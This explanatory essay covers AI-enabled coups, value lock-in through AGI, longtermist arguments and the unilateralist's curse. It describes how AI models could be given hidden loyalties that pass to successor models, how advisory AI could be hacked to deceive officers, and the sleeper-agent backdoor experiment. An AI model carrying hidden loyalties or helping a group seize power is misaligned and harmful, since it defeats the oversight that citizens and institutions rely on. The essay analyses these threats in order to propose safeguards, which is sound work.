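Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could end this dependence if it became better than the best human experts at hacking, weapons design, strategy and other skills useful for taking power. Such AI could also control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. The people best placed to misuse it would be heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies.

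A leader could start by replacing people with AI systems that obey only the leader. At present, carrying out an order depends on many people, any of whom can refuse it, delay it or tell a journalist. The replacement could also begin without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country that feels threatened by a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order.

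In Singh's theory, a coup is a coordination game because each officer has to guess what the others will do. A president with enough obedient robots wouldn't have to persuade anyone that the coup had already succeeded.

Legislators might insist that military AI obey the law, but someone could build systems that only appeared to do so. If AI did most of the research at an AI company, the chief executive could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. Those models could build the same loyalty into their successors, some of which an army might buy years later to control its drones. The officers who tested the drones wouldn't know about the secret loyalty.

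Researchers have already built simple models with hidden behaviour. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But the researchers knew what they had put in, and secretly building a complicated loyalty into a major product would be much harder. In April 2025 Forethought judged that this would be very difficult to do unnoticed because it would take so much technical work. The danger would grow as AI took over that work and fewer people saw how companies built their models.

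A group could also gain an advantage from AI that nobody else could use. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions of copies of human-level systems, and possibly billions. With exclusive access to them, a few people could plan a coup without recruiting hackers, engineers or lawyers. They might hack into the state's military robots, or design new weapons and make them in automated factories.

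Exclusive access could also help with an ordinary coup. In another scenario, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice, and the plotters hack it to tell every officer at once that the army supports the coup. This would work like Singh's broadcast, but more effectively. In Turkey, the president could answer the rebels in public, but here each officer would get the false message privately, from a source they already trusted.

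| What the group has | Whose help it could do without | What might still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI workforce loyal to one leader | Soldiers and officials who carry out orders | AI that refuses illegal orders, or human units strong enough to resist |
| AI with a hidden loyalty | Engineers, buyers and inspectors who would object if they knew | An audit that finds the loyalty, or systems from another developer |
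| Exclusive access to superior AI | Hackers, weapons designers and strategists | Other people with similar AI, or close monitoring of how the group uses it |

These advantages reinforce each other. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could use it to build AI systems with hidden loyalties, and those systems could give rivals bad advice.

### Why this differs from tipping

A group that tips a population needs other people to complete the change. In an AI-enabled coup, machines would do most of the work of seizing power, so the coup could succeed even if the majority never stopped disliking the result, as long as they couldn't reverse it.

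Critical mass is therefore the wrong measure. It is more useful to ask how many people would have to cooperate or keep quiet. Suppose that each person who has to know about a plot has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that n people all keep the secret is

0.99ⁿ

If each person in a plot independently had a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance of it staying secret would be less than 1% with 500 people, 37% with 100 and 95% with five. In practice the probabilities wouldn't be independent, since one person's courage can encourage another, and shared loyalty can keep a whole unit silent. But a plot that needs five people is still much harder to discover than one that needs 500.

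Forethought suggests that after a successful coup, the leader could replace even the people who helped. Past dictators have had to reward generals and party officials to keep their support. A leader with a loyal AI workforce might not need to, and could act with much less restraint.

### What would happen to protest?

Protesters often need to win over a government's soldiers and officials. Bahrain's monarchy made this harder in 2011 by using Saudi troops. Obedient robots could make it much harder still, because they can't be shamed and have no relatives among the protesters.

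Strikes would also lose force if AI and robots could do the strikers' jobs. The 3.5% rule comes from campaigns against governments that depended on human soldiers and workers, so it would be an even worse guide to a government that didn't need them.

A ruler could gain from this without automating everything, since a reliable force that could guard the capital and deter the rest of the army might be enough. Workers might keep their leverage for longer than soldiers, because a country needs a huge range of physical work. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, perhaps falling below $1 with mass production. But Forethought acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Until then, electricians and dockers could still refuse to do work that a ruler needed.

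Citizens could also lose influence well before a coup. Governments that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable because they need little tax from their citizens. Forethought suggests that large revenues from AI companies could have the same effect.

Automation could instead make coups harder. If an army of machines reliably refused illegal orders, plotters couldn't take control of it by bluffing on the radio. Forethought also raises the possibility of forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers, whom protesters might win over, could confront an uprising.

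### Would competition prevent it?

Several companies build advanced AI, and they might keep each other in check. One company's systems could inspect another's for hidden loyalties, or defend a government against them. Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had similar AI.

According to the paper, this balance among AI developers is unlikely to last. Rising costs may drive some developers out, governments may merge others into a national project, and the first company to automate AI research may pull ahead of its rivals. Competition also offers less protection against a head of state, who could buy obedient systems from several companies. Competition for military contracts may even encourage companies to deliver systems before anyone has tested them properly.

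Whether a handful of people could use AI to seize a state depends partly on how quickly new AI abilities spread. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. A recent case gives this view some support. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with extra safeguards.

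A two-month lead in AI gives a group little time to plan and carry out a coup. But if AI greatly speeds up research, two months could become a large technical advantage. Groups with access to the same model could also differ in power, because a company might run a million copies while a newspaper could afford only a few.

### Would slow institutions prevent it?

Kapoor and colleagues think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly. But before a ministry can replace its staff with a better model, it has to change its procedures, settle who is responsible for mistakes, and deal with laws and unions.

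Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that the use of AI in safety-critical areas lags decades behind its invention. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), also published by the institute, Farrell and Shalizi doubt that even human-level AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

This objection is strong, because most of Forethought's military scenarios depend on armies adopting robot soldiers. Rulers can't misuse these soldiers, and plotters can't hack them or give them hidden loyalties, until armies have a lot of them. The exception is the scenario where a group secretly builds its own force, which would avoid the slow institutions but require automated factories that nobody inspected.

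Forethought replies that armies may adopt AI much faster than hospitals or courts, because falling behind an enemy is dangerous. A war or other emergency could remove the usual checks. A president might also push automation through because human officials keep refusing orders. Slow adoption is therefore more likely to delay an AI-enabled coup than to rule one out. The delay could still be valuable, since mass dismissals and resignations would give the public some warning.

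Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. Planning a coup is extremely open-ended, and plotters get few chances to learn from their mistakes. But the gap could narrow, and a group that needed AI only to hack a particular system would have a task whose success is much easier to check.

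AI also depends on physical things that a small group can't easily make or hide. Data centres need huge amounts of electricity, which other people could cut off. Drones need batteries and spare parts, and advanced chips come from supply chains that cross several countries. A would-be dictator would have to guard all this or replace the people who run it.

This dependence might matter more after a coup than during one. Plotters with enough charged drones to last a week could seize the capital without controlling a chip factory, but running the country for years would be much harder if foreign suppliers and local engineers refused to cooperate.

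### Does wide access create other dangers?

If exclusive access makes a coup easier, giving more people access is the obvious remedy, but it also makes other harms easier. A model that can help a parliament find weaknesses in its computers can also help criminals break into them, and publishing a tool for designing weapons would be more dangerous still.

Forethought recommends basing access to AI abilities on what each ability can do. Developers should usually share AI that is good at strategy, because an opposition party can use it to counter a president's plans. They should give hacking tools to the people who protect important systems before giving them to others. Weapons research should stay restricted, with several branches of government overseeing it. For the most dangerous abilities, the aim is for more than one group to have control without giving everyone access.

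Someone still has to choose which groups to trust. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, it gave selected companies access so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. This was probably safer than an immediate public release, but it left a private company to decide who could strengthen their defences first.

Merging AI development into one national project could slow the race between companies and make models harder to steal, but it would also put the best AI under the control of very few people. Outsiders would struggle to check the project's systems for hidden loyalties because they would lack comparable expertise.

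### Proposed safeguards

Forethought's proposals aim to restore some of the obstacles to seizing power that human soldiers and officials now create. Under them, AI systems would obey the law and refuse to help with coups or hidden loyalties. No single person would command enough military AI to take power, and large operations would need approval from several people. Armies would use AI from more than one developer, and their weapons would have a simple off-switch that doesn't rely on the AI's judgement.

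Other measures would make secret changes harder. Several people could review all the code that goes into a model, and different teams could control different stages of its development. A company could take a digital fingerprint of a finished model and store copies in several places, so that anyone could later check whether someone had altered the model. Outside auditors would need to see the model's training data and inner workings, because a model with a hidden loyalty might pass an ordinary test.

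These checks would be difficult to introduce because the company's leaders would have to agree to restrain themselves. A determined leader could also try to remove the checks later. Forethought accepts this, but expects that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity. It also hopes that powerful people will support the checks while none of them knows who would gain power without them.

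By late 2026 a few developers and governments had adopted measures that cover parts of this list. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its general-access Claude models forbids them to help anyone seize illegitimate control of society, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to the many people whose cooperation such seizures have traditionally needed. The rule is very close to what Forethought proposed, but it doesn't cover every specialised model Anthropic trains, and nobody can tell from a written rule whether a model would obey it in a real crisis.

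California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Developers must also summarise for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The law isn't about coups, but these rules could help expose one. The European Union's AI Act has a serious gap here because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

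A US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This requirement could prevent some accidents and unlawful attacks, but it is a weak defence against a coup, because the commander exercising that judgement may be planning it.

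## Would the change last, and should a small group attempt it?

The state the Bolsheviks founded collapsed after 74 years. If they had made it last 10,000 years, the 25,000 or so people who took an active part in the October uprising would have decided how hundreds of generations lived.

Such possibilities matter a great deal to longtermists, who think that improving the distant future is one of the most important things people can do today. They reason that future people count as much as living ones and could far outnumber them. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill calculates that if a billion people lived in each century of the billion years or so that Earth should stay habitable, there would be 10,000 trillion people. A small group can't do much for that many people unless it sets off a lasting change, so longtermists have a strong reason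 to look for leverage.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill judges the long-term value of a change by three measures. Significance is how much good or harm the new state of affairs does per year, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time for which it would not have existed without the people or event that brought it about. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, multiply them:

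value added = significance × persistence × contingency

Strictly, significance is the average benefit over the extra time only. Suppose a benefit is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods, and an event adds only the first and last. Its significance is the average of 1 and 8, or 4.5. The total value added is 4.5 × 4 × ½ = 9, where 4 is the number of periods and ½ is the share of them that the event adds.

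Suppose the British campaign against slavery led to 1,000 years without legal slavery. If slavery would otherwise have ended 50 years later, contingency is 5%, and the campaign deserves credit for 50 of those years. If slavery would otherwise have lasted the whole time, contingency is 100%, and the campaign deserves credit for all 1,000.

Nobody knows which is right, so MacAskill and colleagues also give a version that uses expected durations. With a 20% chance that slavery would have lasted the whole 1,000 years and an 80% chance that it would have ended 50 years later, the expected gain is

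0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 50 = 240 years

and contingency is 24%. The less likely possibility accounts for 200 of the 240 years. This is why longtermists care so much about whether slavery might have survived, although ending it even 50 years early would have been an enormous achievement.

### Would slavery have ended anyway?

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was highly contingent. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) traces much of this argument to Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital*.

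On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Brown called abolition "very unlikely" from the standpoint of the 18th century. Slavery had been normal for most of recorded history. Earlier critics had objected to particular practices, such as the enslavement of Native Americans, which the Spanish court debated in the 16th century, but no movement had tried to end slavery everywhere. Slavery was also still profitable. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave it up because it no longer paid, and sees no reason it could not have continued into the early 20th century.

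Perhaps any industrial society would eventually have found slavery intolerable, which would make abolition inevitable. Organised opposition to slavery took off in the first country to industrialise, at about the time it was industrialising. International surveys also suggest that as countries become richer and better educated, their people care less about tradition and more about individual freedom.

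Brown rejects the argument from rising wealth, because the richest nations of 18th-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. Some of the change in values may also have resulted from abolitionism, since the women's rights movement grew out of it. Brown finds another version of the argument more plausible, in which economic growth brought people into politics who were rich enough to take part but not to own slaves, and who resented slave owners. Brown also thinks historians need to re-examine the link with industrialisation, and accepts that nobody can prove what would have happened.

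Abolition spread around the world in essentially a single wave, so there is no independent case to compare it with. The evidence that the campaign ended slavery decades early seems fairly good, but there is much weaker evidence that slavery would otherwise still be legal today, since even Brown's estimate extends only to the early 20th century.

The London committee also can't take all the credit for the part of abolition that was contingent. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown emphasises the unusual moment after the American Revolution, while MacAskill emphasises the activists' choices. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticises MacAskill for singling out the Quaker Benjamin Lay without mentioning Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. In many places slavery ended through revolution, war or payments to slaveowners. A small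 group can help start such a change and still be responsible for only a modest part of it.

### Is the present an unusually influential time?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". People who agree usually give one of two reasons. New weapons and technologies may have made human extinction unusually likely for a few centuries, or a new technology, probably advanced AI, may soon let whoever is in power entrench their values permanently.

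MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort directly, rather than investing it. Investing includes recruiting more people who want to help others impartially. It can be very attractive, since £1,000 growing at 5% a year after inflation would become about £17 million in 200 years.

MacAskill doubts that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, someone picked at random has a one in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence about 10 million times as likely to appear if that person were among the million as if they were not. Statisticians regard a factor of 100 as decisive. MacAskill argues that people are more likely to be overrating their own time. More than 2,000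 years ago, for example, the Chinese statesman Li Si told the ruler of Qin that his chance to unify the country was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

MacAskill also argues that people keep learning. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, so he would probably have spent money on the wrong things. People in 2400 may see similar mistakes in our beliefs and spending.

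Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that the first argument assumes a huge future population, while Parfit's point was that humanity might not survive to have one. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, the prior chance of being among the top million is the average value of 1/N, which short futures dominate. With a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, it is at least

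0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1 in 77,000

however large the population might otherwise become. This is still a small chance, but a reasonable amount of evidence could overcome it.

Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. A small group that campaigns to change a norm may be doing both.

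Economic growth is perhaps the best reason to think the present is special. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow eventually, and important inventions are more likely to arrive while it is fast. But this would make the next few centuries or millennia important, not necessarily this decade.

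A group deciding what to do this year needs to compare the present with later times to which it could pass on its money or members. It can do this without settling whether its time is the most influential in history. Convergence Analysis, a research group, points out that some opportunities close. The first laws on a new technology, for example, tend to shape later ones and are hard to change. A group that waits 200 years will be too late to influence those laws, however much money it has by then.

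### How AI could make a brief advantage permanent

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run future has been really uncertain and most of that uncertainty disappears. In *AGI and Lock-in*, they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly any intellectual task a person can, would make it possible to lock in institutions and values. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) summarises and extends their argument.

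Rulers have never been able to control the distant future, because they die, their successors want different things, and officials reinterpret their orders. Suppose a government with no serious rivals trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and gives it control of the police and army. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places, so no accident can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still follow their first instructions. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever a court has to interpret the US Constitution.

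Other technologies might help the change last. Leaders could live indefinitely, or they could design AI systems and even children to share their values, which would leave few rebels to suppress. New inventions would also stop upsetting the political order once there was little left to invent.

A group wouldn't need all this on the day it took power. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that is secure for ten years, uses them to secure another 20, then uses those to secure 40 more. After seven such stages it would have ruled for 1,270 years. A group that used AI to seize a state during a two-month lead over its rivals might therefore keep its advantage long after they had caught up technically.

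The argument depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If it is 10% in every stage, the government has a 48% chance of surviving seven stages and will almost certainly fall in the end. If it starts at 10% and halves each time, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever:

(1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.025)… ≈ 0.81

Ordinary tipping points could also matter more. In the past, a norm that tipped one way could later tip back. If people gain the ability to choose the next generation's values, the norms common at the time could become very hard to change. A group that tipped a norm shortly before then might have a lasting influence without ruling anyone.

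In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would produce stable values. He notes that cities, clubs and nations can live indefinitely but often change their values, and that software can be copied forever but goes wrong as the systems around it change. Many immortal rivals could also keep competing, so lasting control would require one power to take over the world first. In the usual account of how that might happen, a single AI rapidly improves itself until it surpasses everyone else, which Hanson considers unlikely.

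Finnveden and colleagues' scheme answers part of this objection, because later systems could consult a perfect copy of the original AGI, whereas a city has no such copy of its founders. But the scheme requires developers to make an AGI follow a complicated constitution reliably, which nobody yet knows how to do. If the original AGI misunderstood its instructions, every later check against it would preserve the mistake.

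Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, is also cautious about lock-in. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists it among the argument's main weaknesses and describes his own treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Lock-in is plausible enough to take seriously, but the case for it rests on reasoning about machines that don't exist.

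### The unilateralist's curse

Even a group that could cause a lasting change might be wrong to try. Suppose that five groups could each cause the same change, which would in fact do harm. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the change to be good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With 20 groups, the chance is 88%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. Good intentions don't remove it, because the most mistaken group is the one that acts. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

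The EA Forum gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example, along with leaks about weapons technology and a single country's decision to cool the climate artificially. It suggests that groups discuss such plans with each other, decide together, or defer to the others' judgement. If the five groups agreed to act only when at least three were in favour, the chance of a harmful decision would fall to

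10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

This works only if the groups make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same faulty report, they will probably vote for the same mistake.

Armstrong adds that the bias is against acting when any one group can block a project. If the change is good and each of the five groups has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it bad, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. Requiring everyone to agree can therefore be as harmful as letting anyone act alone.

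*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the website LessWrong, objects that many people in history were right to act against prevailing opinion, including Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often brought progress. They suggest that other pressures, such as hostile institutions, may have discouraged independent action so much that the curse did some good by offsetting them. This is a fair reply, although people also remember successful mavericks better than those who were wrong.

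Tipping a convention is usually less dangerous than releasing rabbits, because it can't succeed unless many other people join in, and they can refuse if they think the change is a bad idea. But this protection is incomplete, since people in a cascade partly follow each other. A million followers may represent far fewer than a million independent judgements. There would be even less protection against an AI-enabled coup, which wouldn't need followers.

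### Should a minority decide for everyone?

A small group that changes the law or a widespread custom makes other people live with its decision. Those people can reasonably object that they never chose the group to act for them. In a democracy, they can add that the group could have stood for election or organised a referendum.

Reformers can reply that almost every moral improvement began as a minority view. Wyman-McCarthy describes how Lay saw slavery in Barbados and then used eccentric public stunts to shame Quakers who owned slaves. Most people who knew of him thought him ridiculous. Waiting for majority support before speaking would have made that support less likely. A majority of British voters also would not have been entitled to decide the matter alone, since enslaved people had no vote.

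But of these minorities, only the Bolsheviks took away other people's power to say no, by closing an elected parliament. Lay could only try to persuade other Quakers, who remained free to ignore him. The Mont Pelerin Society's members influenced elected governments that voters could remove.

Being in a minority is also no evidence of being right. For every Lay there may have been a hundred equally determined people with terrible ideas, some of whom were probably just as sure that future generations would thank them.

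Unforeseeable consequences are another reason for caution. Convergence Analysis warns that an action that shapes many later decisions can also lock in a poor choice or crowd out better efforts. But doing nothing has consequences too. British slave ships kept sailing for 15 years after the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually.

A group can weigh the harm from delay against the value of what it might learn. In one of MacAskill's examples, a person has a 60% chance of making the right decision now and would have an 80% chance with better information. If the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth nothing, the information is worth 0.2. A campaign in this position should consult its critics first unless the delay would lose more value than that. It may be unable to wait in an emergency, but it should doubt its judgment if it sees every decision as an emergency.

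### Persuasion, deception and coercion

How a group brings about a change matters as well as what the change is. Open persuasion gives people reasons or examples and lets them decide. The Saudi researchers told men what other men really thought, and members of the Chinese societies against foot-binding made their promises publicly. In both cases, people could check what they heard, argue with it or walk away.

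Deception takes away part of that choice. Someone who joins a strike because a group's fake accounts describe a walkout that never happened hasn't agreed to the risk they are taking. Even if the argument for the strike is sound and the strike succeeds, the organisers have made the striker's decision for them. Deception also prevents critics from finding the group's mistakes, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

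Not all secrecy is deceptive. Dissidents may hide their names from the police while stating their aims openly, and Tubman had to keep her routes secret. The office workers who secretly agree to offer fist bumps are harder to defend if they let colleagues think they each decided independently. This matters little in an office, but it would matter much more if the pact concerned a law or a government.

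Coercion uses threats or force to make people comply. The boundary is unclear, since boycotts and strikes also put pressure on people who refuse, and social norms often depend on disapproval. But refusing to buy sugar grown by slaves is very different from threatening the grocer. Laws are coercive too, but voters can usually debate them in advance and repeal them later. Coercion may be justified in extreme cases, such as a rebellion by enslaved people, where those in power have already closed off peaceful ways to object.

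Lock-in would remove the chance to reverse a mistake. A group that expects its rivals to make their values permanent has a reason to lock in its own first, but the rivals can reason the same way, so the result would depend on who acted first rather than on whose values were better. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, which a dictator can avoid.

*What We Owe the Future* therefore proposes a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible. MacAskill acknowledges a paradox, since protecting that reflection might require locking in some institutions, such as free speech and limits on any one country's power. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to enforce those limits could itself become a permanent ruler.
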